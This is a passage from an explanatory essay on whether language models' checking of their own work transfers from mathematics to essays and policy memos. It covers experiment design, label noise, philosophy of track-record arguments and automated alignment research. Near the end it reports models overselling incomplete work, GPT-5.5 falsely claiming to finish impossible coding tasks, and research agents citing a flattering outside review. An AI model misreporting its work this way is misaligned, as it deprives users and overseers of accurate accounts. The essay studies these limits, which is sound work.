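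The human labels were a bigger problem. Readers working alone found fault with 54% of the model's summaries, while readers who saw the model's criticisms found fault with 78%. The second group might have been noticing more real flaws or accepting bad criticisms. To find out, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Readers found the intended flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's criticisms. The criticisms did help readers find real flaws, but even assisted readers missed more than half of the deliberate ones.

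Later studies refined what counts as a good critique. McAleese and colleagues had raters score separately whether a critique caught a known bug, missed serious problems or invented faults. The raters didn't know whether a person or a model had written it. *RealCritic* (2025) points out that some benchmarks treat a critique as good whenever its verdict is right, even if its explanation is poor. It also notes that most benchmarks use solutions collected in advance instead of having models criticise their own.

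A model may notice an error without reporting it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models sometimes recovered from a planted mistake without mentioning it. *MMPCBench* (2026) gave five models flawed inputs, and 46% of the faults that the models noted in their reasoning were missing from their final replies. Verification training could therefore improve a model's reports just by teaching it to mention what it had already noticed. That would help users, but a test needs to score the reasoning and the final verdict separately to distinguish this from better checking.

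### One experiment in full

A direct experiment would start with several identical copies of a model. Every copy first practises giving a score from 0 to 100 for a draft, with a reward only for following the format. The researchers then treat the copies differently:

- The *verdict copy* gets a reward for right verdicts on its own answers to mathematics problems.
- The *answer copy* gets a reward for right answers to the same problems, for the same number of steps.
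- The *untrained copy* gets no further training.

All three take tests in mathematics, law and essay writing. The mathematics problems are new but have an answer key. The law questions have settled answers that were left out of training, such as whether an emailed notice ends a lease that requires a letter. The essays argue for a policy, and three readers judge each one without knowing where it came from. A separate set contains essays with planted flaws, including omissions, alongside clean copies.

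In every domain, each copy judges its own new drafts and a fixed set of drafts, half good and half bad, that the original model wrote before any training. The new drafts test self-verification, and the fixed set shows whether a change came from the checking or from the drafts.

| What could be mistaken for transfer | Control |
|---|---|
| Better drafts, which make approval right more often | A fixed set of drafts, the same for every copy |
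| Easier tasks in the later test | The same prompts for every copy, with the untrained copy tested again |
| A changed readiness to accept | AUROC, and false acceptance at a fixed pass rate for good drafts |
| Familiarity with the format | Practice for every copy before the first test |
| A general benefit of training in mathematics | The answer copy |

A change in how readily a model accepts work is easy to mistake for a change in skill. Suppose the untrained copy passes 90% of good essays and 70% of bad ones, while the verdict copy passes 77% and 50%. The verdict copy's false acceptance rate is 20 points lower, but if the scores for good and bad essays follow bell curves of equal width, both copies have an AUROC of about 0.70. The verdict copy has only become stricter, and raising the untrained copy's cutoff would have given the same result.

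A fourth copy, trained on verdicts with random rewards, would further control for familiarity with the format. The researchers should also calculate AUROC within pairs of drafts on the same question, much as Saunders and colleagues did, so that a copy can't score well by recognising hard questions.

The way the model sees a draft needs a control too. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed 14 models the same error either in the user's message or as part of the model's own reply, and measured

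blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when it is the user's)

The blind spot is the relative drop in accuracy when the error is the model's own rather than the user's. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 28% of the time after its own, the blind spot is 65%. The models tested had no special training in reasoning, and their average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so much of the failure came from how the conversation was set up. In the experiment, every copy should be given the fixed drafts both as its own earlier reply and as a user's text.

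Presentation has less effect on whether models catch natural mistakes. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as a user's text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about sound recordings, found that only two of its models judged their own reasoning better than that of other models. If a copy improved on the fixed set but not on its own drafts, that would suggest it had learned to criticise text without overcoming its own blind spots. It could also mean that training had made its remaining errors harder to find. Having each copy judge the others' new drafts would help to separate these explanations.

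### Working out the transfer ratio

The table gives invented AUROC values for the fixed drafts.

| Domain | Untrained copy | Answer copy | Verdict copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Law | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Essays | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Verdict training raised the AUROC by 0.25 in mathematics and by 0.05 in essays, so the transfer ratio for essays is

(0.65 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.65) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2

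For law, the ratio is 0.12 / 0.25, or 0.48. But training on answers also helped. Compared with the copy trained on answers, the gains from verdict training are 0.20 in mathematics, 0.08 in law and 0.03 in essays, which lowers the ratios to 0.40 for law and 0.15 for essays. These lower ratios are better measures of the transfer of self-verification because they exclude what the model would have gained from learning to solve the problems.

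AUROC can't go above 1, which distorts the ratio when a model starts with a high score. If the untrained copy had scored 0.92 in mathematics, it could have gained at most 0.08, and a gain of 0.04 in essays would give a ratio of at least 0.5. That would look like strong transfer even though the essay verdicts hardly improved. One remedy is to divide each gain by the largest gain possible. In the original example, this gives 0.05/0.40 for essays and 0.25/0.35 for mathematics, and a ratio of about 0.18, close to the uncorrected 0.20. The correction can matter much more when a model starts near the ceiling.

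The ratio is also unstable when the gain in the source domain is small. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated a similar ratio for answer accuracy in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone and divided each copy's average percentage improvement on other benchmarks by its average percentage improvement on mathematics. One copy, trained by imitation, had a ratio of 741.5% on other reasoning tasks.

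The ratio was this large because the copy had improved by an average of only 18% on mathematics, which made the denominator small, and because its accuracy on ACPBench, a planning test, rose from 10.7% to 69.3%, a relative gain of nearly 550%. It got worse on two of the other three benchmarks, and without ACPBench the ratio would have been about −25%. A copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on all four benchmarks, but its ratio was only 79.6% because it had improved much more on mathematics. Researchers should therefore report the two gains as well as the ratio, and shouldn't calculate a ratio if the source gain could plausibly be zero.

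### When the labels are wrong

The essay labels come from readers, who make mistakes. Write a for the share of labels that are right and t for the share of the model's verdicts that are right. Assume equal numbers of good and bad drafts, labels that are equally accurate on both, and label errors that are independent of the model's errors. A verdict matches the label if both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

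at + (1 − a)(1 − t) = 1/2 + 2(a − 1/2)(t − 1/2)

If a and t are both 0.8, measured accuracy is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so a model that is right 80% of the time appears to be right 68% of the time. With the same t, a perfect model would appear to be right 80% of the time.

Noisy labels also shrink measured changes. With labels that are 80% accurate, a true gain of five points is measured as three points. Under the same assumptions, an AUROC's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, 0.6. If the essay gain of 0.05 came from such labels, the true gain would be about 0.083. Assuming the mathematics labels are perfect, the transfer ratio would be about 0.33 rather than 0.2, so noisy labels can make transfer look weaker than it is.

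Researchers can't observe a reader's accuracy directly, but they can estimate it from how often two readers agree. Two independent readers who are each right 80% of the time will agree on 68% of drafts, because they are both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. Working backwards from 68% agreement gives an accuracy of 80%. A majority vote of three such readers would be right about 90% of the time.

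None of this works if the readers and the model make the same mistakes. Suppose one essay in five has a flaw that neither the readers nor the model ever notices, such as the bus memo's assumption about passengers. On the other essays, the readers and the model are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The model's true accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. But it agrees with the readers on every essay with the hidden flaw and on 82% of the rest, so its accuracy measured against their judgments is about 86%. If all their errors were independent, with the same true accuracy for each, the measured figure would be about 60%.

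The general formula has an extra term:

measured accuracy = at + (1 − a)(1 − t) + 2c

Here c is the covariance between the readers' errors and the model's, which is positive if they tend to be wrong about the same drafts. If training teaches a model to approve whatever impresses readers, c can rise while t stays the same. Measured accuracy then improves even though the checking doesn't, and adding more readers of the same kind won't reveal the problem. Saunders and colleagues warn that their measures become especially doubtful if labellers systematically miss flaws. Planting flaws that readers usually overlook provides some protection, because the researchers know those essays are bad.

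### How many drafts would it take?

To compare two copies that each judge their own drafts, a standard estimate of the number of drafts per copy is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two measured accuracies. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. For a true gain from 70% to 75%, perfect labels require about 1,250 drafts per copy. Labels that are 80% accurate turn these figures into 62% and 65%, and the number rises to about 4,000.

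The fixed set needs fewer drafts because both copies judge the same ones. Only drafts on which their verdicts differ can reveal a change. If they differ on 15% of drafts, the numbers are much smaller:

| Test of a five-point gain | Perfect labels | Labels 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy judges its own drafts | 1,250 per copy | 4,000 per copy |
| Both copies judge the same drafts | 470 in total | 1,300 in total |

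At 20 minutes per essay, reading 4,000 essays would take about 1,300 hours for each copy. With three readers per essay, about 2,200 essays would be enough, but they would require over 6,500 readings. Having one reader judge each of many essays usually takes less reading time, with a second reader only for enough of them to estimate how accurate the labels are.

These figures hold only if each draft provides independent evidence. Ten drafts on the same topic provide less evidence than ten on different topics, since a model that misunderstands the topic may misjudge them all. Zubeldia and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole papers instead of individual errors. With about 180 errors across 15 papers in each subject, most systems' detection rates were uncertain by roughly 5 to 9 points either way, so a test of that size could easily miss a five-point gain.

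More essays also can't compensate for too few training runs. Suppose copies given the same training vary in accuracy with a standard deviation of three points. With three verdict copies and three answer copies, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 2.4 points, however many essays the experts read. A true gain of five points would be only about twice that. Ten copies of each kind would reduce the standard error to about 1.3 points.

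## What does a good record on checkable work justify trusting?

Most people who ask a model to check a policy memo won't first run an experiment with several trained copies and thousands of expert readings. If they trust the verdict, they will probably do so because the model checks mathematics and code well. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Where an answer key exists, the model's verdicts on its own work are mostly right.
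2. The same process produces its verdicts where no answer key exists.
3. Its verdicts there are therefore probably mostly right too.

This is a track-record argument. People often use such arguments, as when they trust a thermometer in a new room, and they are usually right to. Here, the second premise is the doubtful one.

### Galileo's telescope

The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher gives the best case for this kind of reasoning in *Real Realism* (2001). He argues that methods people have tested on things they can observe can also justify beliefs about things they can't. He called his argument the Galilean strategy, after Galileo's defence of the telescope.

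In 1610, Galileo had to convince people that the lights he saw near Jupiter were moons rather than something the telescope had produced. *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy* (Magnus, 2003) recounts that he pointed the telescope at distant buildings, whose details anyone could confirm by walking closer. Nobody who saw this in Venice worried that the telescope would fail in London. But many people thought the heavens were a different kind of place, so Galileo also had to weaken the distinction between the heavens and Earth. He showed that the telescope let ordinary observers see details, including some in the sky, that only sharp-eyed people could see without it. He also catalogued changes in the supposedly unchanging heavens.

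Magnus's version of the argument has two premises. The first is that the method gives correct answers up to the vague boundary of what people can check. The second is that the existing reasons for thinking the boundary affects the method's reliability are mistaken. If both hold, we should trust the method beyond the boundary.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen disagrees. Someone who sees a tree reflected in water can also look at the tree and compare the two. Nobody can look directly at a microscopic organism, so the claim that a microscope's image resembles it is an assumption. He thinks a reasonable person may make that assumption or decline to.

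Magnus accepts part of this objection and adds a third premise, that there must be some positive reason to expect the method's success to continue. A microscope meets this condition because it is the same object, used in the same way, whether someone looks at the date on a penny or at a single cell. Kitcher also used his strategy to argue that successful scientific theories are probably true, but Magnus thinks it fails there. Theories in different areas aren't the same object in the way a microscope is, so success in one area gives no comparable reason to expect truth in another.

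A language model uses the same weights to check an equation and a memo, so a good record on equations is some reason to trust its checks of memos. But the same weights can carry out very different procedures, just as a person uses one brain to add up a bill and to judge a friend's marriage. In the Countdown model that Lee and colleagues studied, recognising a correct solution depended on a few attention heads that looked up the target number in the prompt. That procedure wouldn't work on the free-bus memo, which has no target number.

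The phrase "the same process" is also ambiguous. In *Epistemic Circularity*, the philosopher William Alston (1986) points out that one belief can count as a belief about a tree, about a nearby tree, or about one's surroundings, and that each type may have a different reliability. Similarly, when a model checks x = 7, it is both judging its own output and substituting a number into an equation. A record in algebra is mostly evidence about substitution, but the memo check shares only the broader process of judging its own output.

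The other two premises are also weak for current models. DeepSeek-R1 accepted about half of the bad steps in *Hard2Verify*, which is indirect evidence but suggests that reliability can fall well before the limit of what experts can check. There is also good reason to think that this limit matters. A model can test its solution to an equation without repeating the reasoning that produced it, but it usually can't test a traffic forecast that way.

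Kitcher's two restrictions on what counts as success help in judging the first premise. He requires success at tasks that don't tolerate error, and he excludes success that depends on mistakes cancelling out. On Zhang and colleagues' mathematics test, approving every answer would have scored nearly as well as their trained checker, so the task tolerated a great deal of error. The second restriction excludes accidental successes such as a proof that reaches the right answer through a false step.

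The strategy can still work in small steps. Scientists tested electron microscopes against optical ones on objects that both could show, then trusted the electron microscopes with smaller objects. Researchers could similarly test a checker on contest proofs, then on research proofs that experts have examined, and then on the mathematical parts of a scientific paper. Each step would need its own test, and a good record in algebra would justify taking only the next step, not trusting the checker to judge career advice.

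### Why a model can't certify itself

Asking the model how good its essay verdicts are can't replace these tests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century philosopher, compared this kind of procedure to asking a man whether he is honest. His answer wouldn't settle the question, because an honest man and a liar would both say yes.

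Asking the model to compile a record has the same problem, though it is harder to see. In an example by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne doesn't know whether her car's fuel gauge works. Each time it reads "full", she concludes from the reading that the tank is full, and then counts the reading as correct. After many such readings she concludes that the gauge is reliable, but a broken gauge would have given her the same perfect record. Similarly, a model could approve 70 of its essays, reread them, and confirm 69 of the approvals. This would show that its verdicts are consistent, but a model that consistently approved bad essays would get the same result.

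Alston calls this *epistemic circularity*. An argument is epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that source. His main example is sense perception. To check whether someone really saw a goldfinch outside the window, another person has to look at the bird or at a photograph of it. Alston calls a source *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to rely on it, and he thinks perception and memory are probably basic.

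Alston argues that circularity doesn't make these arguments worthless. Suppose that seeing a tree justifies believing it is there, unless there is reason for doubt, and that people don't first have to justify trusting their eyes. They can then use many such beliefs to justify believing that sight is reliable. This argument can't persuade someone who really doubts their eyes, because that person wouldn't accept its premises. In later work, Alston conceded that it offers "a stone instead of bread", because crystal-ball gazing could pass the same test if it were reliable. People deciding which sources to trust need a test that unreliable ones would fail.

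A user deciding whether to rely on a model is in that position. But a model's self-verification isn't basic in Alston's sense, at least for now. Answer keys provide independent evidence in mathematics, and expert readers and planted flaws provide some for essays. The circularity becomes a serious problem only for work that nobody can judge without relying on the model.

### A limit on error in a new domain

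Statisticians have studied a version of this problem, in which a program learns from labelled examples in one domain and then works in another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use the example of a spam filter that learns from many people's email and then sorts the email of a new user. A checker that sorts drafts into good and bad is the same kind of program. Leaving aside a correction for the size of the sample, they prove that

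ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

Here h is the checker, and ε_T(h) is its error rate in the target domain, the share of drafts on which its verdict is wrong. That is what a user wants to know. The right-hand side has three terms:

- **ε_S(h)** is the checker's error rate in the source domain. An answer key makes this easy to measure.
- **½d** measures how different the domains are for the kind of checker in question. Take any two checkers of that kind and compare how often they disagree in each domain. The largest possible difference between the two rates is ½d. Researchers can estimate it from unlabelled drafts, roughly by training a classifier to tell the domains apart.
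- **λ** is the lowest total error that any single checker of that kind could achieve, adding its error rates in the two domains. It is small if one checker could do well in both.

The proof compares h with that best single checker, h*. If h is wrong about an essay, either h* is also wrong about it or the two disagree. The error rate of h on essays is therefore at most the error rate of h* on essays plus the rate at which the two disagree there. Their disagreement rate on essays exceeds their disagreement rate in mathematics by at most ½d. In mathematics, they disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these bounds gives the formula.

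Suppose a checker misjudges 5% of algebra solutions, ½d between algebra and geometry is 0.15, and λ is 0.08. Its error rate in geometry is then at most 28%, the sum of these three numbers. Between algebra and essays, ½d is probably close to 1, because a large model could contain two checkers that agree on every equation but disagree on every essay, and the algebra record would not show which one training had produced. The limit for essays would then be above 100%, so it would not rule out any error rate.

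If the limit is useless, this theorem provides no guarantee, but the checker may still work. Another problem is that measuring λ requires knowing which essays are good. In the spam example, Ben-David and colleagues assume that users mostly agree on what spam is, which would keep λ small. A small λ is harder to assume for domains as different as algebra and career advice.

They also show that a few labels from the target domain can help. If training gives essays a weight of α and algebra a weight of 1 − α, the combined error differs from the true error on essays by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). Giving essays half the weight, rather than none, halves this bound. But a small set of labelled essays gives a noisy estimate, so weighting them too heavily adds another source of error.

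### Estimating accuracy without labels

A user who has thousands of the model's essays, but no labels for them, cannot estimate how often its verdicts are right without further assumptions. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The result holds even for someone who knows everything about the source domain and exactly what the target drafts look like, because the same drafts and verdicts are compatible with different facts about which drafts are good.

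Suppose a checker passes 90% of good solutions and 30% of bad ones in mathematics, and then passes 84% of essays. There are at least two possible explanations:

| | Checker works as it does in mathematics | Checker is lenient with essays |
|---|---|---|
| Good essays passed | 90% | 90% |
| Bad essays passed | 30% | 80% |
| Essays that are good | 90% | 40% |
| All essays passed | 84% | 84% |
| Verdicts that are right | 88% | 48% |

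The user sees only that 84% of the essays passed, which is the same in both columns. The verdicts are mostly right in one column and slightly worse than coin flips in the other. More essays would make the 84% estimate more precise but wouldn't help the user tell which column applies.

Garg and colleagues describe two assumptions that would allow an estimate. The first, *label shift*, is that good drafts look the same in both domains, and so do bad ones, but the proportions differ. The checker's pass rates for good drafts and for bad drafts then stay the same, so the left-hand column must be correct. This assumption is plausible when a model moves from easy algebra problems to a somewhat different mix of algebra problems, but it is plainly false when the model moves from algebra to essays, because a bad essay looks nothing like a bad solution to an equation.

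Under *covariate shift*, a given draft has the same chance of being good in either domain, and every kind of draft in the target domain also occurs in the source domain. Researchers can then give more weight to the source drafts that resemble the target ones. The first condition is fairly safe, because a sound memo stays sound in another collection. The second fails, because a collection of algebra solutions contains no memos. It could hold for some parts of a memo, such as adding up the yearly cost of free buses, if the model has practised similar sums.

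Estimates of a model's accuracy on new data can work well when the data changes moderately. Garg and colleagues set a confidence cutoff so that the share of source examples above it matches the model's accuracy on those examples. If the model is right 80% of the time, 80% of the source examples clear the cutoff. If 65% of the target examples clear it, the method predicts 65% accuracy on the target data. On images and text with changes such as blurred pictures or new subgroups, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But the model was doing the same task throughout those tests. A cutoff from one task can fail badly on another, as one set on trivia questions would have done on Kadavath and colleagues' story completions.

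### When AI does the research

These limits matter for AI research because developers want to hand more of it to AI systems. Research combines work that a program can check with judgments that experts dispute, and a system that works for days has to assess its own progress many times without help.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with the research questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving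 one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering successfully. When four rented machines kept crashing, an agent traced the problem to a missing directory. When repeating an experiment seemed to overturn its main finding, the same agent checked the statistics and found an error. In both cases it had something definite to check against.

The agents didn't claim to have written good papers. Each could send its draft for review to a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. These reviews never recommended acceptance, and the agents' completion reports gave the verdict as "Weak Reject". The experts also favoured rejection, but their verdicts were harsher. Both agents' final reports, however, also cited as important context a much more favourable review from an outside AI tool.

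The reviews raised many of the experts' main criticisms. One agent tried six ways of detecting changed data, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and argued that no such method could exist. Its own reviewer and the human expert both objected that six failed attempts don't establish this. The agent had more than 100 hours left but never changed its approach. Both agents mostly responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Even a correct self-check is of limited use if the system doesn't act on it appropriately.

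Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how accurate the self-reviews were. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have got the same result. The experts also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and the study covered only two projects. A run of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, failed in similar ways, so the result probably doesn't depend on one model or one set of tools. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, which might do better.

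The risk is greater in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps to establish that the next one is safe. They argue that even systems that aren't trying to deceive anyone could produce research with errors that neither the systems nor human reviewers notice. Training for human approval makes this worse because it mainly removes the errors that people can see.

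Combining evidence is a particular concern. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a system is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, they could all be wrong 10% of the time. A model could check each study correctly and still be far too confident in the overall conclusion if it treats their errors as independent.

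Current systems also don't always report their work accurately. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2026 account by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of models overselling incomplete work, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation in their agents' final papers, and the agents abandoned attractive claims that their experiments didn't support. Honest reporting may therefore depend heavily on the task and the instructions.

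In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes seriously the difficulty of evaluating alignment research, but thinks there is "a real shot" at automating it safely. He proposes starting with empirical research, such as experiments on existing models, where people can inspect the code, repeat the tests and see whether predictions come true. Systems that do this well could then help people with conceptual questions, whose answers are harder to evaluate.

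On the optimistic view, each stage only has to produce better tools for checking the next, as the optical microscope did for the electron microscope, so a skill learned in mathematics doesn't have to transfer all the way to philosophy. Human science also lacks an answer key for its most important judgments, and whole fields have been wrong for decades, but it has made enormous progress because later work exposed the mistakes. AI systems could speed this up by repeating experiments and criticising one another's work at a scale people can't match. It is mildly encouraging that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study, when reviewing their own work, identified real weaknesses that they had failed to fix.

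This seems persuasive for research where mistakes come to light before they do much harm. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment research may be different, because people might discover an error only after releasing a dangerous system. A commenter replying to *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong adds that research on AI capabilities eventually faces objective tests, such as revenue, while people can evaluate alignment only with fallible judgment. Carlsmith's plan therefore depends on whether the empirical stage can produce good enough checks for the conceptual stage, and there is little evidence about that yet.

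### Matching the use to the evidence

A user can trust a self-check partially. Some uses need much less evidence that the check is reliable than others do, because a person still reads the work.

| Use of the self-check | Cost of a mistake | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which draft to read first | A little of the reader's time | Good drafts usually score above bad ones on the same request |
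| Flagging drafts for closer review | Some bad drafts get only an ordinary reading | Flagged drafts are bad more often than the rest |
| Discarding drafts unread | Good work disappears | The checker rejects few good drafts |
| Replacing human review | Bad work reaches people who rely on it | A low false acceptance rate on the model's own current drafts |

The lenient checker described earlier passes 90% of good drafts and 80% of bad ones. If it is used to choose between a good draft and a bad one, with ties broken at random, it picks the good one 55% of the time. The advantage is small, but using the checker takes almost no effort. A good record in mathematics may be reason enough to try using a self-check to choose between drafts, with readers comparing a few dozen pairs to make sure it doesn't pick the worse draft more often.

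The same checker is moderately useful for flagging. If 40 of 100 drafts are bad, it flags 14 drafts, and 8 of those are bad. That is about 57%, compared with 40% overall, so a reader with limited time should look more closely at the flagged drafts. The rest still need an ordinary reading, because they include 32 of the 40 bad drafts.

Discarding the flagged drafts would also lose 6 good ones. That might be acceptable for advertising slogans, since the model can write another hundred in a minute, but it would be a poor way to select research ideas, where one unusual proposal may be worth more than all the others. Anyone who discards flagged work should keep reading a random sample of it, since otherwise nobody will notice if the checker starts rejecting more good work.

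Replacing human review requires far more evidence, and the record from mathematics can't provide it. If a checker rejects all of n randomly chosen bad drafts, researchers can be 95% confident that its false acceptance rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% would therefore take about 300 bad drafts with no mistakes. If 40% of drafts are bad, experts would have to judge about 750 drafts to find that many. They would need to repeat the test whenever further training changed the model or its drafts, and the test would cover only flaws the experts could recognise.

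A city council might reasonably let a well-tested model check the bus memo's word count and sums without a second reader, but a transport expert should still read the forecast. The nurse could use a self-check to find weak reasoning in her page of advice, but no number of labelled drafts could justify letting the model decide whether the new life would be worth the lost years.
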